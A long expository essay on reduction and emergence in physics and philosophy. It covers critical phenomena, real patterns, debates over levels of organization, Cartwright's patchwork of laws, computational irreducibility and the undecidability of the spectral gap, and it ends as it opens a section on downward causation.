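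In the renormalization picture, the transition in a finite sample spreads over a small range of temperature, which becomes three times narrower each time the sample doubles in width. A drop of water 3 millimetres across is about 23 doublings wider than a molecule, and 3²³ is about 94 billion. The transition is therefore blurred over roughly a hundred-billionth of the critical temperature, or a few billionths of a degree. After 23 rounds of averaging over blocks that double in width each time, the most persistent detail of the material has shrunk to about two millionths of its original size. The details become negligible long before the blocks are as large as the drop, so explaining why they no longer matter doesn't require an infinitely large drop.

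Computer simulations also support Butterfield. Every simulated grid is finite, often only tens or hundreds of sites wide, so its transition is visibly rounded. The rounding shrinks as the grid grows, in the way the theory predicts, and physicists use it to measure the exponents. The infinite grid is an idealization, like the frictionless piston. It is much easier to work with than a finite grid, and we can calculate the error it introduces.

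Batterman still has a point that explaining why different systems agree is a different task from explaining why one of them behaves as it does. A complete calculation for one drop of water would give its density at every temperature, and another would give the magnetization of one magnet, but neither would show that the agreement between them is no accident. Showing that requires comparing whole families of possible systems and finding that their differences fade. The comparison still uses only the interactions of the parts and ordinary statistics, so this explanation is also derived from the parts.

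### Dennett's real patterns

Higher-level descriptions are easy to make up, and most are useless. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett proposed a way to tell which ones to take seriously. Roughly, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every detail, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. The description can contain some errors if it saves enough work to justify them.

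A board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells takes a million bits to describe, one for each cell. If the board contains only a glider, 24 bits are enough: 20 for its row and column, 2 for its direction, and 2 for which of its four shapes it is in. A player using only the rules has to update all million cells at every step, while a player using the glider law changes only the row and column. This is so much less work that it makes sense to keep the word "glider" even though the law fails in collisions.

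The same test distinguishes money from jade. If we know that something is money, we can predict a great deal about what people will do with it without asking what it is made of. Someone who knows only that a stone is jade can predict its density roughly, and has to find out which mineral it is to do better. The exponent of 0.326 does very well on the test because this one number applies to a large family of fluids and magnets. Membership in a constellation does badly because it tells us only roughly where to look for a star.

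Under Dennett's test, whether a pattern exists is a matter of fact, independent of anyone's interests. This fills a gap in Yudkowsky's claim that levels belong only to our maps, which leaves out that some maps can be short because of how the territory is arranged. But the test doesn't determine where a pattern comes from. If gliders hummed by a separate law of nature, "gliders hum" would still pass easily. A real pattern may or may not be derivable from the basic laws, so showing that a higher-level law is real in Dennett's sense doesn't show that it is autonomous in Broad's.

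### Whether the laws or the explanations differ

Fodor thought special sciences exist "because of the way the world is put together", not because particles are too small for us to see. Loewer thinks Fodor wavers between a claim about our knowledge and a claim about the world itself, that the laws of the special sciences are independent facts alongside the laws of physics. Loewer calls the second claim "immensely implausible", and the cases support him. The peg, the coins and the critical point all involve parts that follow the basic laws without exception, and where a derivation exists, as it does for the critical exponent, it needs no extra law.

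Physicists who speak of autonomy usually mean something more modest. Bishop, in *The Physics of Emergence*, quotes Erwin Schrödinger's expectation that living matter works in a way "that cannot be reduced to the ordinary laws of physics". Schrödinger attributed this to the arrangement of the atoms, which was unlike anything physicists had tested, and not to any "new force" on them. Bishop also quotes Anderson, writing in 2011, on the "intellectual autonomy" of two levels of understanding, particle physics and the physics of solids. Anderson considered them autonomous because new concepts compress an impossibly long calculation into ideas a human mind can hold, which is close to Dennett's test.

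There are therefore two kinds of explanation. The particles are enough to explain why a particular peg or drop did what it did. To explain why wood and steel, or water and a magnet, behave in the same way, we show which of their differences don't affect that behavior. Natural selection may be another law that holds across different materials, since it needs only things that vary and pass on their variations. Such laws differ from the laws of particles in what they mention and how widely they apply, but they don't add any new rules for electrons.

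In one sense, such laws still do not depend on the basic ones. The basic laws and the arrangement of the particles fix the critical exponent, but it may well stay the same if the basic laws change. If molecules attracted one another by a quite different short-range force, water would boil at another temperature and its critical point would move, but the difference in density between liquid and vapour would still shrink to zero with an exponent of 0.326.

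## The view that nature is not arranged in levels

Broad's orders, Anderson's ranked sciences and Fodor's special sciences all depend on the idea that nature is arranged in levels, with particles at the bottom and chemistry and biology further up. Some philosophers think that there are no such levels. They usually attack the version of the idea that Oppenheim and Putnam set out in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958).

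### Six levels

Their levels, from lowest to highest, are elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Everything above the lowest level must be made up of things from the level directly below, and nothing may have a part from a higher level.

Oppenheim and Putnam asked whether all the sciences could one day become a single science, and they thought the only serious way to unify them was to explain wholes by their parts, which they called *micro-reduction*. Their standard was looser than the one Nagel published three years later. It required a theory of the parts to explain every observation that the theory of the wholes explains, and to be at least as well organised, but not to supply a bridge law for every term.

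The levels matter because micro-reductions can be combined, so if molecules explain cells and cells explain animals, then molecules explain animals. Oppenheim and Putnam agreed with critics that it would be "fantastic" to explain even a simple regularity of psychology directly from subatomic physics. But someone might explain it by the behaviour of neurons, the neurons by their biochemistry, and the biochemistry by atomic physics. They thought it utopian to hope to reduce a whole branch of science while skipping a level.

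They also saw that someone could cheat by inventing a property called "Tran", meaning "being an atom of a transparent substance", and then explaining why water is transparent by saying that all its atoms are Tran. To prevent this, they allowed each level only the vocabulary that scientists normally use for it, which for particles meant position, time, mass-energy and electric charge.

As evidence, they listed successes at each step, including the structure of DNA and Gresham's law, which economists explain by the choices of individual people. Fodor later made the same law his chief example of something that resists reduction, but he was asking for a physical description of money, which is much harder to give. They added that wholes form out of parts that existed before them, in evolution, in growth and in the laboratory, so the parts and their arrangement presumably cause what the wholes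 are like. Broad could have accepted this argument, because it supports supervenience but leaves open whether anyone could derive what the wholes are like from their parts.

### Where the layers break

Oppenheim and Putnam placed each thing by what it divides into without remainder. A phone booth divides into molecules but not into cells, so it belongs with the molecules. This rule has some strange results. Table salt contains no molecules, only sodium and chloride ions, so a salt crystal of any size belongs on the level of atoms, with a single helium atom. A neutron star, which is usually heavier than the Sun, does not divide into atoms, so it belongs on the bottom level with the electron.

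People do not fit well either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) gives the example of blood, which contains water and vitamins that are not part of any cell. About a third of the water in a human body lies outside the cells, as does the mineral in the bones. Because the body has these parts, the rule places a human being on the same level as the phone booth.

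Oppenheim and Putnam had considered a milder case, a man in a phone booth, as a combination of things from different levels. They answered that a complete theory of men and a complete theory of phone booths would together cover the combination. The same answer works for cells and the fluid around them. So these examples don't fit neatly into levels, but they give little reason to doubt that the parts explain the body.

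Size is no better a guide to level than composition is. The single-celled bacterium *Thiomargarita namibiensis* can grow to three quarters of a millimetre across, which is about a hundred times the width of a human red blood cell and larger than the smallest insects. Some gypsum crystals in a Mexican cave weigh more than an elephant. Parts of the same whole can also differ greatly in size. In a human cell, the DNA molecule in the largest chromosome weighs about seven billion times as much as a sodium ion.

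Interactions are also not limited to neighbouring levels. A single photon can change the shape of one molecule in the retina, setting off a chain of reactions that alters the electric current through a whole cell. Larger things do not always change more slowly than smaller ones either. Potochnik, in *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels* (2021), notes that a small solder joint in an old water pipe deforms very slowly, but the resulting failure of the whole water system is sudden.

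Angela Potochnik's main objection is that no revised definition of levels always puts things of the same kind on the same level. If the parts of a thing are always one level below it, a sodium ion in an elephant's body is on the same level as the elephant's liver, because both are parts of the elephant. But another sodium ion is part of a glass of salt water, and if the elephant drinks the water, that ion changes level. If things on one level must instead have the same kinds of parts, organs cannot be the level below organisms, because many multicellular organisms have no organs.

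The revised Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a similar case. A blue whale and a yeast cell are both organisms, but the whale's parts include organs and tissues, while the yeast's include a membrane, a nucleus and mitochondria. The whale's parts also include gut bacteria, which are organisms themselves.

### Peaks, nests and scales

William Wimsatt kept levels but thought they had to be discovered. He pictured a graph showing how regular and predictable things of each size are. He expected it to have peaks, for instance around the sizes of atoms and molecules, and he thought of levels as these peaks. A peak at the size of a wing would help to explain why engineers can ignore the wing's quarks. But it is unclear how anyone would count regularities to draw the graph. Wimsatt also accepted that the peaks blur together in complicated systems. Anatomists, physiologists and geneticists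 study the same animal through different sets of variables, which he called perspectives. Where even the perspectives blur together, he spoke of a "causal thicket". He thought the brain, the mind and society were mostly thickets.

Carl Craver limited the idea of levels further, to levels within a single mechanism. His standard example is how an animal remembers its way around. At the top level, the animal finds its way. One level down, a region of its brain, the hippocampus, forms a map of the surroundings. Below that, connections between neurons grow stronger, and below that, receptor molecules open and let ions through. Each item is a working part of the one above, so it has to contribute to what the whole does, not just lie inside it. These levels don't extend across nature, so it makes no sense to ask whether a sodium ion in the memory mechanism is on the same level as one in the eye.

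Eronen argues in *Levels of Organization* (2015) that Craver's levels do not extend across even a single mechanism. In the mechanism of memory, for example, receptor molecules in two different kinds of neuron are parts of different sub-mechanisms. By Craver's definition they are therefore not on the same level, so memory has no single "molecular level". Craver has since suggested that being on the same level is unimportant. In that case "lower level" means little more than "working part of".

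Markus Eronen therefore proposes using two simpler ideas, *scale* for how large or fast something is and *composition* for what it consists of. He also doubts that scientists depend on levels as much as philosophers suppose. The phrase "cellular level" appeared in fewer than 3.5% of about 16,500 articles published over ten years in *The Journal of Neuroscience*. Searching for one phrase is a crude test, since a scientist can think in levels without using the word. Biology textbooks commonly organize their material by level, and Eronen and Daniel Brooks later defended levels as a rule of thumb, arguing that they help scientists take a system apart and decide where else to look for an explanation.

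Potochnik replies that parts and wholes are enough to account for such cases. A biologist can take a cell apart without believing that it belongs to a level. She thinks dividing things into parts gives us nested sets, like boxes inside boxes, but nothing that lines up one set with another. She allows that proteins may have real levels of structure, but she wants scientists to establish this case by case rather than assume it.

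Her example of how plants and animals spread shows that different rules can be useful at different distances, even when the things that spread are the same. Where a species spreads depends mostly on chance over a few metres, on other species over a kilometre or so, on habitat over tens to hundreds of kilometres, and on climate across a continent.

### What is left of the question

Giving up levels does not settle whether chemistry and biology follow different rules. We can still ask whether the behaviour of any whole follows from its parts, their arrangement and the basic laws. For example, we can ask whether the known forces between ions imply that a salt crystal is brittle and dissolves in water, without knowing which level the crystal is on.

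If nature is not arranged in levels, reductionists lose Oppenheim and Putnam's hierarchy, but they can do without it. Explanations can sometimes skip a level, as when Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer explained superconductivity in metals by the behaviour of electrons and the lattice of ions, with no molecules in between. Weinberg's arrows of explanation don't need levels either, since they connect generalizations according to which explains which.

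Anderson's examples don't match the rows of his table, even though the table suggests that each new row has new laws. Ammonia and sugar behave very differently, but both are molecules, so they belong to the same science.

Losing the levels is a bigger problem for someone who believes in new basic laws. If nature had six sharp levels, each step up would be a natural place for a new law to begin. Without them, a believer in McLaughlin's configurational forces has to explain which arrangements of particles produce a new force and why, and cannot simply say that it begins at the level of life. Broad's account can still work, because it needs only wholes of some definite kind, such as silver chloride.

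### The banknote in the square

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (1994), in *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws*, argues that we have no good reason to believe that the basic laws hold everywhere. Everyone in the dispute so far has assumed that they do, whatever other laws there may be.

Cartwright takes her example from Otto Neurath, who remarked in 1933 that a physicist could not predict where in St Stephen's Square a thousand-dollar bill would land if the wind swept it away. Most people read Newton's law, that force equals mass times acceleration, as true of every body in every situation. Cartwright adds the condition that nothing interferes. One obvious objection is that only another force could interfere with a force. She answers that physicists cannot apply mechanics to anything until they have a model of the situation to which the theory assigns forces. For the banknote there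 is a model of the Earth's pull but, she says, none of the wind. Believers in universal laws say that such a model must exist even if nobody ever finds it, a claim Cartwright calls faith.

She grants that mechanics succeeds very well where it has good models. But engineers build an aeroplane to fit the models they have, and physicists shield their most precise instruments from outside influences. She argues that such successes show a theory is true in its domain, but not that its domain is everything. In *The Dappled World* (1999), in a passage reprinted by the Irish Arts Center, she describes the laws as "a patchwork, not a pyramid". Nature may have different laws in different domains, with no systematic relation between them.

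This doubt goes beyond the usual ones about reduction. Cartwright chose a case in which nothing gets larger or more complex, and she asks whether laws established in the laboratory also hold in the street. She also rejects supervenience, which Broad accepted, because she sees no reason why a complete microscopic description of the banknote should fix everything else about it. If she is right, chemistry and biology could have rules of their own without any new force appearing as particles combine, because physics never completely governed those cases.

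Cartwright admits that the believer in universal laws is right about one of her own examples. Pulses of light usually spread out as they travel down an optical fibre, but they keep their shape if the fibre and the laser match in the right way. When physicists first tested this in 1980, their equipment happened to match well. Anyone who had seen only such pulses might have thought that all pulses in good fibres were stable, and Cartwright asks how many prized laws are local in the same way. But a more general theory of light and matter explains both why the pulses are stable in these fibres and why they spread in others.

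Carl Hoefer's *For Fundamentalism* (first published in 2003) starts from hydrogen. Solving the Schrödinger equation for one proton and one electron gives a stable atom and the pattern of light that hydrogen emits, without any adjustment to make the answer fit. A hydrogen atom in a laboratory instrument is presumably much the same as one in a living room, so the simplest hypothesis is that the same law governs both. Nobody can solve the equation exactly for most other atoms, but Hoefer attributes this to human limits and doesn't take it as evidence that the law fails. He thinks it unfair to demand a calculation for the burning fuel in a car engine before accepting that the law holds there, since few believers in basic laws say that anyone could do one.

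Cartwright replied that a theory holds, roughly, wherever its concepts can describe all the relevant features of a situation, inside or outside the laboratory, and that hydrogen atoms in different places are subject to different influences.

By that standard the wind looks like a poor example of something outside mechanics. Air molecules strike a banknote in the wind harder on one side than on the other. A breeze of 5 metres per second pushes on a note facing it with about 0.15 newtons, roughly fifteen times the note's weight, but it pushes on a pound coin with only about a fifteenth of the coin's weight. That explains why, as Cartwright says, she can drop a coin from an upstairs window into her daughter's hands but probably not a paper tissue.

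Cartwright would say that this is only a rough model, and that we can't assume the rest of the wind works the same way, because that is the point in dispute. That seems fair, but our inability to predict where the note lands doesn't support her either. Tiny differences in the gusts grow into large differences in the path, so mechanics implies that a forecast would be hopeless even if every molecule of air obeyed Newton's laws exactly. Failing to predict an outcome counts against a law only if people could have predicted it had the law been true.

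Hoefer concedes that quantum mechanics has no general rule for writing down the energy expression that the Schrödinger equation needs for every system. He also believes that today's theories only approximate the real laws, and he would accept Cartwright's picture as the more accurate one if physics were already finished. The lack of a general rule is less serious for chemistry, because molecules consist of electrons and nuclei, and physicists know how to write down the energy of those to a very good approximation.

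The patchwork has its own problem, which Cartwright illustrates with two creation stories. In one, God writes the laws of physics and chooses the first arrangement of matter, and St Peter only has to calculate what follows. In the other, God writes down every regularity in the world separately, and St Peter has to find a first arrangement that makes them all true together. For example, if a law of biology sends a cat to the left, no law of physics may send its atoms to the right. Cartwright answers that God might still give St Peter the second, harder job. That is possible, but her view is very hard to test, because she takes a bad fit between a theory's models and the world to show that the theory does not apply there, not that it is false.

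## Whether higher-level laws can be derived in principle

If Cartwright is wrong and the basic laws hold everywhere, we can still ask whether a reasoner with unlimited time and memory, like Broad's archangel, could derive the laws of chemistry and biology from them. People who doubt it usually have one of three obstacles in mind. The calculation may be too large for any computer. It may have no shortcut, so that the only way to reach the result is to work through every step. Or the question may be undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer it in every case. Unlimited time and memory would remove the first two obstacles but might not remove the third.

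### The size of the calculation

In quantum mechanics, it takes two numbers to describe a particle with two possible states, one for each state. Two such particles have four joint arrangements, and their quantum state needs a number for each. Every further particle doubles the count, so N particles need 2^N numbers. For 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, or some 20 billion for every atom in the visible universe, and a typical protein has more than 10,000 electrons.

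In *The Theory of Everything*, the physicists Laughlin and Pines (2000) agreed that the Schrödinger equation for electrons and nuclei covers air, water, rocks, fire and people. But they said that nobody could solve it accurately for more than about ten particles, and that no future computer would do so either, because of a "catastrophe of dimension". They called the approximate methods "art keyed to experiment", least reliable where there are few experiments to go by. They listed the phases of liquid helium-3 and the high-temperature superconductors among the cases where these methods had failed.

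Physicists and chemists mostly avoid this barrier by never storing the full state. In his Nobel lecture, *Electronic structure of matter*, Kohn (1999) called the barrier an "exponential wall" and described *density functional theory*, the way around it that he found in the 1960s. The theory works with the electron density, the average number of electrons near each point in space. On a grid with ten points in each direction, storing the full state of ten electrons takes 10³⁰ numbers, while storing the density takes 1,000, however many electrons there are.

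Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the electron density of a system's lowest-energy state determines all its other properties. A simple argument shows why this is true for a molecule. The density has a sharp peak at each nucleus, and the steepness of the peak gives the charge of the nucleus. Anyone who has the density can therefore work out which nuclei are where and write down the molecule's Schrödinger equation. So some formula gives the energy from the density alone. Part of this formula is the same for all systems of electrons, but nobody has a practical way to calculate that part exactly, so people approximate it.

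An exact and practical version of density functional theory probably does not exist. According to *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (2007), anyone who had one could quickly solve every problem in QMA, a class of problems whose answers a quantum computer could check quickly but probably could not always find quickly. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) adds that results of this kind concern only the worst cases, and that nobody knows how far those are from the systems people care about. The worst cases may also matter little in nature. If a quantum computer could not find a material's lowest-energy state in a reasonable time, the material would probably not reach that state by cooling, since a quantum computer could simulate the cooling. Glass is a familiar example of a material stuck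 above its lowest energy, since its atoms would have less energy as a crystal.

Laughlin and Pines also made an argument that does not depend on how powerful computers are. Some properties of large samples are exact. For example, the magnetic flux trapped in a superconducting ring is always a whole-number multiple of h/2e, where h is Planck's constant and e is the charge of the electron. They argued that an approximate calculation cannot predict an exact result, and concluded that "there is no link" between the equation and such facts.

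The conclusion doesn't follow, because a law can be derived without an approximate calculation. In a superconducting ring, the electrons move in pairs, and a single quantum wave describes all the pairs. The wave has to join up with itself after going once round the ring, so its phase must change by a whole number of turns. A magnetic flux Φ through the hole contributes 2eΦ/h turns. If 2eΦ/h is a whole number, the flux is exactly a whole number of units of h/2e. This argument doesn't require computing the state of any electron. It assumes that electrons pair up, but Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer explained the pairing with known laws.

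Laughlin and Pines are more convincing when they write that someone locked in a room with only the equations could not work out such rules. Anderson made the same point about what people can discover without experiments. But Broad's archangel could store all 2^N numbers and calculate the flux from them.

### Derivation without a shortcut

Some calculations would be long on any computer because they have no shortcut. Bedau's 1997 definition of weak emergence covers cases like this. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls the same idea *computational irreducibility*. Nobody can find the state of an irreducible system after a million steps with much less work than computing all million steps.

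Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* that many natural systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no shortcut can predict their behavior without working through the steps. His *Principle of Computational Equivalence* states that almost any process that is not obviously simple is as sophisticated a computation as any other. This would include brains and mathematical methods, so in general they could not predict such systems faster than the systems themselves evolve. The principle is a conjecture, and researchers have proved irreducibility only for particular systems.

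Irreducibility does not rule out derivation in principle, because a simulation is a derivation in which each step follows from the rules and the previous step. *Computational and Conceptual Emergence* (2022) accordingly classifies weak emergence as "inferential", meaning that it concerns what people can infer, and distinguishes it from emergence that concerns concepts or what exists.

A more interesting worry is that if the parts are irreducible, there might be no simple laws about the whole. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), tested this on the simplest systems they could find. Each system is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, a cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible colour combinations, and a rule assigns black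 or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram had numbered them from 0 to 255 and studied them all.

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for coarse-grained laws, which they tried to find as follows:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells, and choose a way of summarizing each block with one symbol.
2. Run the original rule for N steps on every possible trio of neighbouring blocks.
3. Check whether the new summary of the middle block depends only on the old summaries of the three blocks. If it does, the summaries obey a law of their own. If not, try another way of summarizing.

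Carroll and Parola later used this test to define emergence. With blocks of four cells and two symbols, there are 65,534 ways of summarizing to try.

In rule 146, for example, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if exactly one neighbour is black and the cell itself is white. Suppose we group the cells into blocks of three and call a block black only if all its cells are black. Three adjacent cells can all be black only if those three and the cells on either side of them were all black one step earlier. A solid black stretch of three or more cells therefore loses one cell at each end at every step. So a block will be black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks are black now. This simple law, rule 128, holds without exception even though the pattern of individual cells looks random.

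Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained laws for 240 of the 256 rules. Their later paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), gives the same count and lists the 16 exceptions, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of each made by mirroring it, exchanging black and white, or doing both. They suspected that a bigger search would find laws for these too, and argued that almost every such system becomes simple at a large enough scale.

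The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds because it includes many rules that were simple to begin with. Among the complicated ones, the only rule they could call irreducible based on a proof was rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can. One of the laws they found for it, that the pattern white-black-white-black-white never appears after the start, is true but useless. They also described an artificial system whose cells carry two labels, one following rule 110 and the other following rule 128. The system as a whole is irreducible, but the second label on its own follows a simple law. So irreducible parts do not rule out simple laws about the whole, but it takes luck or insight to find a summary that works.

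Ruffini and Castaldo (2026), in *From "More Is Different" to Algorithmic Emergence*, proved how far finding a useful theory of a system's behaviour depends on luck. They distinguish this from generating the behaviour, which anyone with the laws and the starting conditions can do by simulation. They treat a theory as useful if it shortens the description of what observers see and keeps doing so for new observations.

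Their first result is that an observer's record of a system may have no short description. In a row where every cell copies its right-hand neighbour at each step, an observer watching one cell sees the starting row pass by, one cell at a time. If the starting row was random, so is the record. There are far fewer short descriptions than possible records, so fewer than one record in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. This holds for any observer because it depends only on the number of descriptions and records.

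Their second result is that even when a shorter description exists, no method that always finishes is guaranteed to find one. An unlimited search will eventually succeed, but nobody can calculate in advance how long it may take. This proves a version of Anderson's claim that being able to reduce phenomena to fundamental laws does not imply being able to reconstruct them from those laws. Ruffini and Castaldo note that symmetry and similar structure can still make a shorter description feasible to find, and that the second result would not apply to an observer who could solve problems that no computer can.

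### A computer inside a crystal

A theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936 limits that search. The *halting problem* is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. No program can do this in every case. If one could, we could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop, and then did the opposite of what was predicted. A problem is *undecidable* if no single procedure answers every case correctly in finite time.

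To show that questions about matter can be undecidable, physicists have designed theoretical models of matter that act as computers. *More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) does this with the Ising model, the grid of two-state sites that explains critical points. It describes blocks of sites whose energy is lowest exactly when the bottom row is the correct output for the top row. When these blocks tile a plane, each row of blocks represents one time step of a cellular automaton such as rule 110, and a magnetic field along the top edge sets the starting row. The lattice at its lowest energy is then a complete record of the automaton's history.

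They then added magnifiers, which are blocks of sites that are all 1 if a certain cell is black and all 0 if it is white. If the magnifiers are large enough, the magnetization of the whole lattice depends almost entirely on how many of the automaton's cells are black on average over all time. No procedure can compute that average for every automaton and starting state, so none can compute the magnetization of every such lattice from its interactions. Gu and colleagues concluded that laws about such properties "cannot be deduced from first principles", and that a theory of all the particles might not explain everything.

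Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved a similar result for quantum matter. The *spectral gap* is the difference between the lowest energy a system can have and the next lowest. Materials with a gap behave quite differently at low temperatures from those without one, and some famous open problems in physics ask whether a particular system has one. Cubitt and colleagues constructed an endless family of model materials, one for each whole number n. In each of them, identical sites with a fixed number of quantum states form a square lattice, and only neighbouring sites interact. The material numbered n has a gap if a certain universal computer halts when given the input n, and has none if the computer runs forever. The construction goes roughly like this:

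1. *Store the computation in a state of matter.* Nothing in a lowest-energy state changes with time, so the state has to contain the whole computation at once. It is a quantum combination of "the clock is at 0 and the computer is in its starting state", "the clock is at 1 and the computer has done one step", and so on. The interactions between neighbours raise the energy of any state in which a step does not follow from the one before.
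2. *Supply the input.* The digits of n are the digits of an angle that appears in the strength of one interaction. The computation begins with a known quantum algorithm that extracts them.
3. *Make halting cost energy.* The state in which the computer has halted gets a small extra energy. In a single long computation, however, this energy shrinks towards nothing as the system grows.
4. *Run many copies.* A second layer of the material consists of tiles that fit together only in a pattern that never repeats and contains squares of ever larger sizes. A copy of the computation runs along one edge of each square. If the computer halts, every square that is large enough adds a little energy, and the number of such squares grows with the area. If it never halts, none of them adds any.
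5. *Turn the energy into a gap.* The construction adds a gapless system whose energies start from the total in step 4, and one separate state with zero energy. If the computer halts, the total grows without limit and lifts the gapless energies out of the way, which leaves the separate state alone with a gap of at least 1 above it. Otherwise they stay at the bottom and there is no gap.

If the computer halts only after a very long time, a small sample of this material looks gapless and continues to look gapless as it grows, until a gap suddenly appears at some size. No general calculation can determine that size.

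*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extends the theorem from a square lattice to a chain of sites. Other proofs cover the boundaries between phases and the coarse-graining method of renormalization.

The size of a spectral gap can depend on what happens at a sample's edges, so Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026), in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, defined it by the energy needed for local disturbances in an infinite material without edges. Whether this gap is zero is still undecidable. But they found an algorithm that gives proven upper limits that get as close to the true gap as desired. No algorithm can do the same with lower limits. If a material has no gap, the upper limits fall towards zero and show that any gap must be tiny. If it has one, they level off above zero, but in general nobody can tell whether they have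 stopped falling. Xu and colleagues applied the algorithm to a much-disputed magnet, whose spins sit at the corners of a lattice of triangles and hexagons, and proved that its gap is at most 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between neighbours.

Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, found that an arbitrarily small change to the interactions can remove the undecidability in chains. A chain has no room for the tiles, so special marker sites divide it into segments, each with its own copy of the computation. Each marker adds half a unit of energy, and the segment beside it lowers the energy by very slightly more than half a unit. For a segment ten sites long, the difference is less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ of the strength of the interactions that produce it. Any fixed extra energy per marker, however small, outweighs this difference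 in all segments beyond a certain length. Only computations that halt within that length can then affect the gap, and a finite calculation can check them all. The undecidability therefore depends on the two half-units cancelling exactly, which no real material could guarantee. It is unclear whether the square lattice is equally fragile, since its pattern of tiles is much more rigid.

### Infinite lattices and single cases

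The most common objection is that all these materials are infinite. For a finite lattice, the energies are the solutions of a finite matrix problem, which a computer can solve to any accuracy given enough time. The archangel could therefore calculate the spectral gap of any actual piece of matter. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) mentions critics who think this makes the theorem about the gap meaningless. That goes too far, because the theorem is true and rules out any general method of extrapolating from small samples.

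Gu and colleagues grant that most scientists would call finite systems computable, but they reply that physicists need infinite systems to understand finite ones, as with phase transitions. That comparison works against them. An infinite grid is a good guide to a drop of water because the drop's behavior approaches the grid's at a known rate as the drop grows. The undecidable lattices have no computable rate, so the infinite lattice may have an energy gap while every sample that could fit in the universe looks gapless. The uncomputable value for the infinite lattice would then be wrong for those samples.

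An undecidable problem always covers infinitely many cases. For any single material, either a program that just prints "gap" or one that just prints "no gap" gives the right answer. The theorem is that no single program gives the right answer for every material.

Cubitt and colleagues also proved that, for any consistent list of mathematical axioms of the usual kind, the family contains particular materials for which the axioms prove neither that there is a gap nor that there is none. A standard way to find one is to take a program that works through every possible proof from the axioms and halts if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs forever and the matching material has no gap, but by Kurt Gödel's theorem the axioms cannot prove that the program runs forever. Every material in the square-lattice family for which the axioms cannot settle the question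 is gapless, because if its program halted, following the program to that point would prove that there was a gap.

### Whether "undecidable" means "governed by other laws"

What can be derived in principle depends on whether the archangel can complete infinitely many steps. If it can, it can run the program forever and see whether it halts. If it must finish after some finite number of steps, however large, it has the same limits as Turing's programs and cannot always tell that a material is gapless. In that case, some properties of infinite lattices are not deducible from the basic laws even in principle, and they would be strongly emergent under a literal reading of Chalmers's definition.

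The rules of the Game of Life don't determine whether its gliders hum, so a law that they hum would add something to those rules. But two infinite lattices with the same interactions can't differ in whether they have an energy gap, so a further law of nature would have nothing left to determine. Gu and colleagues suggest that where proof fails, physicists might take the value of a property as an axiom, based on evidence from experiments or simulations. Such an axiom would be a guess about what the interactions already determine, and it could be wrong.

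Abbott's argument from the Game of Life has the same difficulty. People can build a working computer out of gliders, so no procedure can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. Abbott takes this to be a law of computers that is independent of the rules for cells yet has consequences for the cells, which he calls "downward entailment". But the proof uses the rules to show that the glider computer works, and then applies Turing's theorem, which is mathematics and holds in any world. So the law can be derived, even though many of the individual outcomes it concerns cannot. Abbott also says that the only forces in nature are the fundamental ones.

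A derivation can also fail because it lacks a premise. In the 1870s Ludwig Boltzmann derived the result that a gas left to itself spreads out and becomes uniform. Josef Loschmidt objected in 1876 that for every such motion of the molecules, mechanics also allows the exact reverse, in which the gas gathers together again. Boltzmann had assumed that the velocities of molecules are unrelated before they collide, which does not follow from mechanics. Sticker (2026) argues in *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation* that such assumptions belong neither to the theory of the parts nor to the theory of the whole. On this account, no criterion separates weak from strong emergence, since reductionists and their opponents can classify the same case differently.

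Boltzmann's case can be settled. His assumption describes how the molecules of ordinary gases are arranged, and the archangel knows the arrangement. If every velocity in a gas that had spread out were exactly reversed, the archangel would correctly predict that the gas would contract again. Almost no actual gas starts out that way, and the reason lies in the earlier state of the universe, not in the size or complexity of the gas.

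## Whether a whole can change what its parts do

Broad's archangel relies on electrons and nuclei obeying the same laws inside a complex whole as anywhere else. Some scientists and philosophers think that a whole can act on its parts, so anyone who knows only the parts will miss some of the causes. The psychologist Donald Campbell named this idea *downward causation* in 1974. His example was the jaws of termites and ants, which work as efficient levers. Insects with better levers tended to leave more offspring, so the laws of levers help explain which proteins the jaws contain and which DNA the insects carry.

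### A wheel and a computer program

The neuroscientist Roger Sperry, who believed that conscious thoughts govern the firing of nerve cells, compared the mind to a wheel rolling downhill. The wheel carries its molecules along, and each molecule's path depends on the size and speed of the whole wheel. In *Physics and the Real World*, the cosmologist George Ellis (2005) similarly argues that a person's decision to move an arm causes the movement and makes huge numbers of electrons and protons behave in a certain way.

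A computer is a clearer case than an arm, because engineers know how every part works. A chip contains many transistors, which are switches. A voltage on one part of a transistor sets up an electric field that lets electrons flow through another part or stops them. A program is a pattern of charges in the computer's memory that determines which switches open and when. If someone replaces a weather forecasting program with a chess program, the electrons in the same chip take different routes.

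Nobody disputes these facts, but a whole could be responsible for what its parts do in two different ways. It could *constrain* them, with ordinary forces from the other parts keeping each part on a certain path. Or it could *override* the basic laws, so that a part moves in a way that the ordinary forces on it don't account for.

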